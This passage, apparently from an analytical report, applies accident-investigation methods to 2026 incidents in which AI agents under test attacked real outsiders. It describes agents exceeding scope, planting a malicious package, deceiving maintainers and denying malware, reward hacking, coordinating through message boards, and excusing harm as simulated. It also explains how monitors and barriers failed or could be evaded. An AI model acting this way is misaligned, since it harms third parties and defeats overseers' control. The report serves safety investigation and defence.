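In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It names impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that led other agents away from their goals.

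All three belong in the tree, but none was rare at OpenAI. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, and OpenAI had deliberately trained the research model to be persistent. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and several OpenAI researchers told METR that these models generally tended to set up message boards.

The agents' persistence, the impossible tasks and the message board were connected. A persistent agent with an impossible task keeps looking for another way to complete it, so it is more likely to find a message board or start one. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part in the board when their tasks were harder and when they reasoned for longer.

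The outcome is better described as rare. In late July, OpenAI reported that it had found no other activity as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's phrase comes from a chapter about the models' behaviour, so the company may not have meant it to explain the whole incident. But agents had obtained forbidden internet access in May, June and July. A company that regards the result as a coincidence may overlook conditions that had been producing milder versions of it for weeks.

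OpenAI's three factors also all concern tasks and models, and none is a decision by a person. But in the blog post it published with the report, OpenAI concedes that early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, whereas in the report it wrote only that some of them "could have".

The report covers the lower levels of the AcciMap in detail, including the package service, the agents' actions and the missing monitors. It gives the dates of the research and security teams' important decisions but not the reasons for them, and it leaves the teams' handling of warnings to a separate review that was still under way in August. It does not examine the executives' role. METR's investigators could not fill these gaps because the safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation were outside their scope.

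The separate review would need to establish whom the internal team told in May, what the on-call staff knew on 27 June and who approved the restart. If the warnings never reached OpenAI's leaders, the company needs a better way to pass them on. If the leaders received them but put the schedule first, a better reporting system would not have prevented the attack.

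## Which safeguards failed, and how can an investigator show it?

A causal tree works back from what happened. Investigators can also start from the safeguards and ask which should have stopped the event, whether each was in place, and why it did not work. Chemical engineers call this barrier analysis. A barrier is any technical or human safeguard that should keep a hazard from causing harm or limit the harm.

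### Swiss cheese, bow-ties and Tripod Beta

The British psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese in a row. Every slice has holes. Some are mistakes that people make at the time of the accident, and others are latent conditions, such as a bad design or a missing procedure, which can go unnoticed for years. An accident happens when the holes line up and the hazard passes through every slice. The picture helps explain to a manager why one mistake rarely causes a disaster, but it is less useful to an investigator because it gives no way to find the holes or work out why they lined up.

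A bow-tie diagram is more specific. The analyst writes the loss of control in the middle, such as "an agent acts on an outsider's system". Threats that could lead to it go on the left and possible consequences on the right, each joined to the centre by a line. The analyst then draws each barrier on the line it blocks. Network isolation goes on the left because it prevents the event, and the victim's backups go on the right because they limit the damage. A barrier protects only against what travels along its own line, which is easy to forget when a lab only lists its safeguards.

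Engineers usually draw a bow-tie before anything has gone wrong, whereas Tripod Beta, a method that grew out of research for the oil company Shell, is used after an accident. The investigator divides the accident into a series of events and marks the barriers that should have prevented each one. A failed barrier was in place but did not work. A missing barrier is one the company should have had, under its own rules or ordinary good practice, but did not. Some versions add a class for barriers that worked as designed but were too weak.

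The barrier's class determines what the investigator looks for next. If the barrier failed, the investigator looks for the act that defeated it, the circumstances that made the act likely, and the management failure behind those circumstances. If the barrier was missing, the investigator goes straight to the management failure, because nobody had to defeat the barrier on the day of the incident.

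Each classification needs its own evidence. A document can show that somebody intended the barrier, a configuration record can show whether it was in place during the run, and a log can show whether anything tested it. Investigators can easily overlook the log, but if no agent tried to cross a network filter, they should record the filter as untested rather than successful.

### Putting numbers on barriers

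Layer-of-protection analysis, which the CCPS set out in a 2001 book, adds arithmetic. The analyst takes one scenario and estimates how often something will put the barriers to the test. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. Each barrier has a probability of failure on demand, the share of demands it fails to stop. The formula is:

event frequency = demand frequency × the product of each barrier's probability of failure on demand

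Here is an example with invented numbers. Agents at a lab try to reach something outside their test 1,000 times a year. The lab has three independent barriers (a sandbox, a filter on outgoing connections and a live monitor), and each fails one time in ten. The lab can expect 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 attempt a year to get past all three.

The multiplication is valid only if the barriers fail independently. Suppose half of the sandbox's failures and half of the filter's have the same cause, such as an engineer who sets up both from one faulty template. That cause defeats both barriers in 5% of demands, and they fail together by coincidence in about another 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). The pair therefore fails about 5.25% of the time instead of 1%, and the lab can expect about 5 events a year. If the monitor depends on the same template, the lab can expect about 50, and adding a fourth barrier with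 the same weakness would leave the number at about 50.

Engineers count a safeguard only if it would work on its own, does not depend on the other safeguards or on whatever caused it to be needed, and can be checked. Few of the safeguards in the 2026 incidents would have met all these conditions.

The formula also separates demands from barriers, which people often confuse after an accident. A lab can go years without an event because its barriers are strong or because nothing has tested them.

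### Anthropic's four incidents

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that Irregular built. One incident consisted of four runs, so there were seven runs in all, each with a single agent.

In the test that went wrong four times, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, the model spent most of the session attacking its intended target without success. It then looked for anything else belonging to the fictional company and found a real company with a nearly identical name. It downloaded the email addresses of the real company's users, read chat histories and deleted an account. It also came across accounts that other AI agents had probably left there. The attack ended when the real company's system stopped responding.

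Claude Mythos 5 decided to plant malicious code on PyPI, where it expected its fictional target to install it. It spent most of the session getting an account there, looking first for a phone number to register with and then for money to pay for one. It then published the package, and 15 outside machines installed it before PyPI removed it less than an hour later. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that check new packages for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into that company's live database.

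An internal research model lost its target partway through the task because the test environment automatically shut the target machine down after 24 hours. The model scanned roughly 9,000 targets while looking for it. It concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, broke into an unrelated company's system, downloaded files and installed a way to control that system remotely. It later recognised that the company was real and stopped.

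The fourth case involved the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had tried to abort its task and could not. It gained administrator access to an outsider's machine, changed the settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information. The run ended only because the model reached the limit on how much text it could process.

### What each barrier did

The table scores seven barriers, using Tripod Beta's classes where they fit.

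| Barrier | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Research model | Early Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Checks before the run | Connection check missing; name check failed | Connection check missing | Connection check missing | Connection check missing; abort command did not work |
| Scope in the prompt | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Live monitoring | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
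| Log review | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Model's recognition that the target was real | Failed: it knew and carried on | Failed: it considered the possibility and dismissed it | Worked, but after the break-in | Failed: it had brief doubts and carried on |
| Outsiders' defences | Failed | Partly worked: PyPI removed the package, but a scanner leaked credentials | Failed | Failed |

Some of these scores are inferences. For example, Anthropic lists careful validation of the internet connections among the measures that could have prevented the incidents, which suggests that nobody did it. If somebody made a quick check and missed the open connection, the barrier was present but failed, and an investigator would ask what the check involved rather than why there was none.

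The best evidence on the name check comes from Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Irregular usually checks that a fictional company's name does not belong to a real company or website, but this time it missed a real domain. It attributes the miss to human oversight, adds that the domain was not widely known, and notes elsewhere that new domains appear constantly. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that these are three different causes: a failure of process, an unavoidable limitation and an accident of timing. He is right that the difference matters, because Irregular's proposal to check names again before every run helps if the domain appeared after the first check but does little if the first check was careless.

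Woodward also complains that the account gives no dates or named owners for the repairs, so outsiders cannot verify it. Irregular examines only the matching-name case in detail. Even a perfect name check would not have prevented the other three incidents in the table.

Irregular and Anthropic describe the prompt differently, but their accounts can both be true. Irregular says the instructions included the target's name and the internal addresses where the model should find it. Anthropic says none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope or limited where the model could search. Telling an agent where its target is does not forbid it to look elsewhere. A human tester might infer that limit, but these agents did not, so it is fair to score the limit as "missing".

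The prompts made a false claim about the environment instead of setting a limit. Anthropic now asks its partners to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies when the network settings are wrong, whereas a false claim gives the model a reason to think that a real website is part of the exercise. When researchers replayed the Opus 4.7 run with a note from the operator prohibiting access, the model left the real company alone. Written boundaries are still fairly weak in long runs, because Mythos 5 became much less likely to obey a reminder after only a few more steps.

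The model's own recognition was a weak barrier, since it ended only one run out of seven, and only after the damage was done. The outsiders' defences should not count as the lab's safeguards, even where they worked, because Anthropic had no say in how PyPI screens packages and the companies had not agreed to serve as anyone's safeguard. Irregular points out that the company with the matching name lacked several common security practices, which helps explain why the attack succeeded but not why the test could reach the company.

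### One misunderstanding, several barriers

Several of the barrier failures listed separately in each column had the same origin. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. The misunderstanding defeated the network isolation and made the statement in the prompt false, and the false statement made it harder for the models to recognise a real target. In the formula's terms, these barriers had a common cause, so multiplying their failure rates would have greatly underestimated the chance of them all failing together. Anthropic concluded in August that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. OpenAI's and Meta's tests with Irregular had the same faulty configuration.

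Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. But the isolation failed in every run with an open connection, including the thousands without an incident, so the low rate is not evidence that it worked. Incidents were rare because most agents never looked for anything outside the exercise. Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, so even behavior this rare will occur from time to time.

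In three of the four incidents, the agent turned to outsiders after it got stuck: one could not find the flag, one had lost its target to an automatic shutdown, and one had accidentally cut its target off. A lab can therefore reduce the demands on its barriers by making sure that its tasks are solvable and its targets stay up. Anthropic now requires its partners to confirm that each challenge can be solved in principle. This check takes little effort and helps whatever state the barriers are in.

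### Would a monitor have stopped them?

An investigator who marks a barrier as missing should have some evidence that it would have helped. Agent testing has an advantage here over the chemical industry, because a lab can run a monitor over the saved transcript and see what it flags. Anthropic did this for the first three incidents it knew about.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Research model | Opus 4.7 |
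|---|---|---|---|
| Filters from Anthropic's public products | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Classifier that approves or denies a coding agent's actions | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 7% | Denied 55% |
| Monitor that reads transcripts afterwards | Would probably have missed it | Caught it | Caught it |

The first row makes the filters look more useful than they are. They triggered almost as soon as they processed the instructions, because the instructions describe a hacking exercise, so they would have blocked the test itself. Even when Anthropic gave them only the model's actions, they flagged more than 40% of the steps in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. The filters could not tell permitted hacking from forbidden hacking, so they are no use as a barrier in a hacking test.

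The classifier in the second row has the opposite problem with the research model. Anthropic had instructed the classifier not to block the intended activity in capture-the-flag exercises, and this attack resembled an ordinary exercise unusually closely.

Irregular describes the same difficulty from the tester's side. The logs of these tests are full of attacks, nearly all of them legitimate, so existing tools raise alarms constantly. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that this seemed like a problem to solve before offering a testing service. Anthropic's results show that the technical problem is nonetheless real.

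The third row is the most relevant to whether the safeguards were independent. The monitor missed Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. It caught the research model, but Anthropic thinks it would probably have missed that one too if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. A lab might list "the model recognises a real target" and "a monitor reads the transcript" as two barriers, but here they succeeded or failed together because the monitor's verdict followed the model's own.

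Replays of this kind show only what a monitor would have flagged in a run where nothing interfered with the agent. If a monitor had blocked an action, the agent would have done something else next. In a small number of replays that continued past the block, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried to get round the block and was blocked again. Anthropic has since built monitors that block attempts to leave a sandbox, and reports that they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. Since it built them with these incidents in mind, the result is encouraging but only weak evidence that they would catch the next incident, which may look different.

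### The AI Security Institute's test

Unlike Anthropic, AISI had chosen to run its test without some of the barriers. It tested seven models on two simulated networks between 25 and 28 July, in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against outsiders on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

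Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort. An agent searched the public internet for keywords from its task and found a software project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It proposed a change containing malicious code, then emailed both maintainers under false names to press them to accept it. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that traces the attempt over 34.5 hours. When an outsider warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to back up the denial. It also left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

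| Barrier | Score | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Absent by design | AISI gave agents internet access so that they could download tools |
| Developers' safety filters | Absent by design | AISI switched them off to measure the models' full ability |
| Checks before the run | Failed | Faulty prompts made some tasks look impossible within the rules |
| Scope in the prompt | Missing | AISI did not tell agents what they must not do online |
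| Live monitoring | Missing | The alert came from general security monitoring, on the fourth day of the test |
| Log review | Worked, afterwards | It found all 19 known actions |
| Model's recognition that the target was real | Unclear | AISI calls its evidence mixed |
| Outsiders' defences | Mostly worked | A maintainer refused the code, and another person opened it only in an isolated environment |

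Tripod Beta's two main classes, "failed" and "missing", do not fit the first two rows. AISI decided to run without network isolation, so the isolation did not fail, and "missing" suggests an oversight. The investigator should find out who made that decision, what they assumed about the agents, and what they put in place of the barriers they removed. In a chemical plant, an engineer who disables an alarm for a test normally needs permission and a substitute, such as a person watching the gauge, because removing a barrier that fails one time in ten makes events ten times as frequent. Removing two such barriers makes them a hundred times as frequent. AISI removed two and did not monitor the evaluation as it ran.

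Similarly, AISI explains that the missing instructions had not seemed necessary for models with safety training. In effect, AISI was relying on that training as the barrier without having tested how well it worked under these conditions.

Willison was surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing at all, and found the attacks on real targets entirely unsurprising given that the filters were off too. AISI did have a sandbox to keep the agents away from its own systems, and AISI found no attempt to break out of it. On a bow-tie diagram, that sandbox blocks the path from the agent to AISI's systems, but no technical barrier blocked the path from the agent to the public. AISI's statement that nothing escaped and Willison's surprise are therefore both reasonable.

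Outsiders stopped the worst of the agent's behaviour, but it briefly gained access to the isolated environment in which someone tested the suspicious code. AISI concedes that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people's vigilance. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also scanned around 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour.

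The failure rate was fewer than 1 in 10,000 simulations at Irregular and 10 in 122 runs at AISI. These rates are not strictly comparable, because the models and tasks differed and the two organisations counted different things. AISI's agents knew they had internet access, and some had prompts that made the permitted route look hopeless. Still, the gap is so wide that it would be unwise to apply one test's failure rate to another.

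### When the hazard looks for the gap

Barrier models come from industries where the hazard is passive, such as hot acid in a pipe. In Reason's Swiss cheese model, an accident happens when holes in the barriers line up by chance. An agent can search for those holes, and if one barrier blocks it, try another. Mythos 5 tried many email providers before it found one that PyPI accepted. An engineer who had tested only one provider and seen it refused might have concluded that the barrier worked.

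This makes the formula's central figure unreliable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a barrier stops nine attempts out of ten. A lab that counts each run as one demand will expect a failure in 10% of runs. But if the agent makes 20 different attempts in a run, each with an independent 10% chance of success, it will get through in about 88% of runs.

The actual risk may be higher, because repeated attempts are not independent chances. If there is a gap that an agent is capable of finding, an agent that keeps trying will almost certainly find it. Other agents can then use the same gap, as they did with the accounts left behind during AISI's test. Failure rates also go out of date with each new model, and investigators can't look them up in a table as engineers can for relief valves.

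The objection is strongest for cases like Hugging Face, where agents defeated an existing control. It is weaker for Anthropic's tests, where nobody had to search for the open connection and the models used only basic techniques against the companies they reached. An ordinary barrier analysis works well for faults like that one, and a competent check before the run would have found the problem.

One reply is that the formula's structure is still useful even if its numbers are not. An investigator can still use it to ask how many demands there were, which barriers faced them and what those barriers had in common. Independence between barriers matters more when an agent is searching for a way through, because it only has to find a weakness that several barriers share. OpenAI's shared credential, for example, let agents that were supposed to be separate work together. AISI now says that good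 containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries, which means the model's good behaviour cannot count as a barrier.

Detection also matters more, because searching takes many attempts and each one is a chance to catch the agent. Suppose the agent from the last example keeps trying until it gets through or a monitor ends the run. If the monitor checks each attempt before it takes effect and catches half of them, the agent gets through only about 9% of the time. Even a mediocre monitor can therefore make a fairly good barrier out of one that would almost certainly have failed. But if the monitor catches only one attempt in a hundred, the agent gets through about 91% of the time.

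That calculation assumes that the monitor has an independent chance of catching each attempt. A monitor that relies on the model's reasoning may miss all of them for the same reason. It helps to add a second monitor that checks data the model does not write, such as the network traffic that raised the alarm at AISI. Labs also need to test their monitors. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which is voluntary US guidance, treats validating and securing monitors as a separate practice from monitoring.

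For the same reason, detection has to happen during the run. A review weeks later may identify the victims, but it comes too late to protect them. After the AISI incident, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said that detection after the fact would not be enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that labs moved quickly to lock down their tests after that summer, but their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do.

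A live monitor in a hacking test needs a written scope to distinguish allowed hacking from forbidden hacking. Anthropic now asks its partners to give the monitor this scope and to end the run when the agent goes beyond it. Nobody had written down the scope of the tests that went wrong at Irregular and AISI, so a monitor could not have identified the limits of the exercise any better than the agents could.

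## Why did the model act as it did, and can that be established?

Investigators of industrial accidents treat "human error" as a reason to keep asking questions. The crew at La Porte undid the wrong nuts, but the useful findings were the missing training, procedure and markings that made the mistake easy. Aviation has a formal scheme for this, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which covers the unsafe act, the conditions that led to it, the supervision and the organisation. Ezell and colleagues cite it as a precedent.

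A finding of "misalignment" should likewise be the start of an inquiry. A lab that blames an attack on a misaligned agent has reported only that the agent was disposed to act against its developers' intentions. Engineers can't correct that disposition until they know where it came from and what triggered it. METR (2026) plots incidents on two scales, overreach (how far an agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deceptiveness (what it did to avoid detection). These ratings can help a lab choose which incidents to investigate, but they don't explain the incidents either.

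In one way a model is easier to investigate than a human operator, because a lab can put it through roughly the same situation a hundred times, changing one detail each time. Tracing the behaviour to its origin is harder, because a model learns from a huge number of tasks whose combined effect its developers can't fully predict. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users in 2025, the company could conclude only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem.

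### System, contextual and cognitive factors

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent's behaviour into three groups. System factors are the same in every task, while contextual factors are specific to the particular task and its surroundings. Cognitive errors happen during the run, when the agent overlooks or misunderstands something, makes a bad decision or carries out its decision badly. The examples in this table apply the scheme to the run in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI.

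| Factors | What they cover | Possible example | Information needed to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, the harness | Training in which the model learned to excuse risky acts as simulated | Training records, change logs, access to the exact model |
| Contextual | The task, the tools, the information available | A prompt that wrongly ruled out internet access | Prompts, tool settings and errors, what the tools returned |
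| Cognitive | Observation, understanding, decisions, execution | Treating a real software registry as part of the exercise | Written reasoning, actions, timestamps |

In this scheme, cognitive errors are the causes closest to the incident, but they arise from system and contextual factors, so an investigator who finds the agent's mistake still has to look for the factors behind it. The labels describe behaviour, and using them doesn't imply that an agent thinks as a person does. Investigators can likewise use "wanted" for what an agent pursued and "believed" for what it wrote.

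The scheme produces hypotheses, but there is often too little public information to choose between them. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Copilot may have failed to recognize that the instructions didn't come from its user, or it may have recognized this and followed them anyway. These two faults need different fixes, but an outsider can't tell which occurred without Copilot's reasoning and logs. The main disputes about the 2026 incidents are also about whether an agent misunderstood its situation or understood it and continued anyway.

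### What METR asked for

In July 2026, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two sets of questions.

Investigators should establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. They should also ask whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

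The other set concerns how the behaviour arose in training. Much of a modern agent's training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. METR wants to know whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause.

METR asks for three kinds of experiment:

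- **Rerunning the models** in similar situations can establish which conditions bring the behaviour out.
- **Classifying the training data**, by having an AI model search the records for similar incidents, can establish how often the behaviour occurred in training.
- **Removing part of the training data** and training again, which researchers call ablation, can establish whether that part caused the behaviour.

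Ablation tests whether the model would have acted the same way without a particular part of its training. It is by far the most expensive of the three because the lab has to train another model. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

OpenAI has mainly done the second kind of work, and Anthropic has done some of all three. METR and Redwood Research studied the attack on Hugging Face, but the agreed scope did not cover the origin of the behaviour in training.

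### Did OpenAI's agents want answers or knowledge of the scorer?

The alignment chapter of OpenAI's technical report describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to find clues about the scorer.

To investigate why agents joined the attack, METR had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour for recruitment. Each agent that joined could have several motives.

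| Motive found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target of the test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI readers also chose a main motive for each agent, which was the scorer in about 60% of cases and solutions or records of other runs in about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of these motives, so the choice of a main one depends heavily on how the reader separates the two. A record of another run could also serve either purpose, since it might contain an answer or a clue about how the scorer judged that run.

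The agents' behaviour is better evidence than these percentages. Most of the agents already had the right flag, so they had little reason to break into another company for it. That supports METR's view, although some agents had no clear plan and hoped to find something useful.

The dispute matters because it affects the remedy. If the agents were looking for answers, protecting the answers better would give them less reason to target outsiders. It would do little to stop agents that already had an answer and wanted to disguise how they got it. To address that behavior, the lab needs to find out why an agent that considers its task impossible keeps trying to get a pass. OpenAI and METR do agree that this was reward hacking.

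The evidence is clearer that the agents knew they were breaking the rules. METR checked 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that an agent had decided the attack was an intended part of its task, and found none. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Across about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

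### Were Anthropic's incidents operational failures or alignment failures?

Anthropic's models, by contrast, generally wrote that their targets were part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic largely accepted these statements and judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure, in which the models acted on false information they had been given. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model said it believed. This reversal is more credible because the July interpretation was more favorable to Anthropic, which sells the models.

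Its researchers tested the models' explanations in several ways. In one test, they showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised signs that the systems were real in only 1% of its actions. Some of that gap arose because nobody had asked Mythos 5 to judge whether its surroundings were real, and it didn't address the matter in 27% of its actions. But in the other 72%, it described real results as part of a simulation.

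The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether it might be affecting real systems. Just after it committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of its answers. That share fell to roughly 15% within about 200 actions and was near zero when the model published the package, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown. When the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, the model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers instead of 13%.

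The most useful experiments used resampling. The researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, edited what it had just seen, and counted how often it still took the same action. If a model attacks only because it thinks the target is simulated, signs that the target is real should stop it.

| Model | What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Added signs that the system was real | It noted that the target might be real in 88% of replays instead of 11%, but acted about as often as before |
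| Mythos 5 | Added a flat statement that the machine was on the public internet | It never used its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one |
| Internal research model, after recognising a real company | Replaced the company's name with a fictional one | It backed off in none of the replays, instead of 5.5% |
| Internal research model | Put a statement that the situation was real into its reasoning | It backed off every time |
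| Opus 4.7 | Added a record of a business that had existed for years | It acted against the site in 67% of replays instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | It acted in 23% of replays, mostly just reading |

These results show differences between the models that a single label for all the incidents would hide. Mythos 5 fits the honest-mistake explanation worst, because stronger evidence changed what it wrote but not what it did. Opus 4.7 knew the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack, and in replays it questioned that assumption only 1.5% of the time. Its main fault was not checking whether it had permission, and it mostly held back once something indicated that it didn't.

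The research model is somewhere in between. It tested at length whether the internet was real and reached the wrong answer, as it did in 75% of replays of that stage. When the researchers asked afterwards whether it had been biased, its answer acknowledged at least some bias every time. It had also lacked a way to end an impossible task. When its instructions said it could do so without penalty, it gave up in every replay within four turns of finding its target gone.

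That last result supports the operational explanation, since better instructions might have prevented the attack without any change to the model. Tests of reminders about scope support it too. A reminder just before a harmful step stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays, but in only 40% if the model had taken three more turns since reading it. Anthropic suspects that a model continues a course of action mainly because it has already started. If so, a lab can't rely on a single warning at the start of a day-long run.

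Resampling has two weaknesses here. The researchers restarted each model partway through a run, so the model saw a history of its own earlier actions and may have continued in the same way for that reason alone. Another model also generated some of the responses that would have come from outside systems.

Anthropic also used interpretability tools that try to translate a model's internal activity into words. At 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated. At 44 of these (19%), a tool's description suggested that the surroundings were real. This could mean that the model had doubts it did not write down, but such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Its researchers also sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

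Choosing between the two labels is probably a mistake. Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. A model that checked whether its target was real and whether it had permission would also have prevented them. An investigation that settled on only one of these causes would leave the other unrepaired. The case for an alignment failure is strongest for Mythos 5 and weakest for the early version of Opus 4.6, which tried to abandon its task eight times.

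### Testing other models in a replica

An investigator also needs to know whether the behaviour is peculiar to one model. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. An AI auditor simulated the outside world and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting a malicious package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Out of 150 runs, the newer models did so much less often than Mythos 5.

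| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Opus 5 | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did improve on Mythos 5, as Anthropic says, but neither did better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7, which are older. These figures therefore suggest something unusual about Mythos 5 rather than steady progress between models. A fairly low score in this test also doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, since Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four separate runs.

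The percentages are hard to interpret. The auditor was trying to provoke the models, which probably raised the rates. A more basic problem is that the models took harmful actions only when they believed, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people in it as bots or actors. A model that misbehaves in a replica it has recognised may behave differently towards a real company. It may also mistake a real company for a replica, as happened in the original incident.

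A separate test gave models ordinary programming tasks that they could not finish without crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Sonnet 4.6, an older model, had the highest rate, 70%. The behaviour therefore also occurs outside hacking exercises, and on this measure Mythos 5 is not unusual compared with older models.

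### Where did the behaviour come from?

To find the origin of the behaviour, OpenAI searched the models' reasoning and actions in millions of past runs for misconduct it had missed. It found tasks in which training had rewarded such behaviour. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but its tools couldn't do this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and was rewarded.

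OpenAI calls this kind of behaviour out-of-scope infrastructure probing. It became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the research model that drove the attack on Hugging Face. Other kinds of cheating also became more frequent, mostly looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history. These findings make it plausible that training taught the model to look for workarounds whenever the intended route was blocked, but they don't prove it. The model was also becoming more capable, and a more capable model can find more workarounds whether or not training rewards it for doing so.

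OpenAI found that agents with more reasoning were more likely to join the message board, and there are at least two possible explanations. Longer reasoning may make an agent more inclined to break the rules, or it may give the agent more time to come across the board. An investigator could distinguish between these by comparing agents after the same amount of work, or by looking only at agents that had already found the board and checking which of them joined in. The explanation affects the choice of remedy. Limiting reasoning would help in either case, but it would also prevent OpenAI from measuring the model's full capability.

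OpenAI thinks the board had a similar origin. It trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes some of them learned from this to cooperate through any channel they could find.

An experiment at Anthropic provides some evidence for the link between rewarded cheating and the attack. Researchers built a simplified version of the Hugging Face incident, including notes left by other agents, and tested nine models on it. Eight were Anthropic's ordinary models, and none attacked. The ninth, a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking, attacked in 38% of runs. OpenAI's review lacks this kind of comparison. However, the experiment used a different company's model and a much easier attack, so it supports OpenAI's explanation without confirming it.

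Anthropic searched its training records for biased reasoning, in which a model justifies ignoring a rule or inconvenient evidence. Mild forms appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes but did not become more common as training went on. In Mythos 5 they fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% late. In about 0.025% of that model's training episodes, it excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's card and reasoned that this was acceptable in a sandbox. The surroundings were in fact simulated in these cases, and the intended solution was unavailable for some of the tasks.

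If training had consistently rewarded this habit, it should have become more common, but it did not. Anthropic therefore concludes that its training did not directly encourage the habit, and says it has not found a single root cause.

Anthropic found a decision that probably made the problem worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One included a few early exercises designed to teach the model to respect boundaries, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only if it accepted failure. The other left these out and also penalised unnecessary questions to the user. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found it much more usable, and some weak evidence suggested that the exercises made models lazy. Anthropic released the second version, but now regards removing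 the exercises as a mistake.

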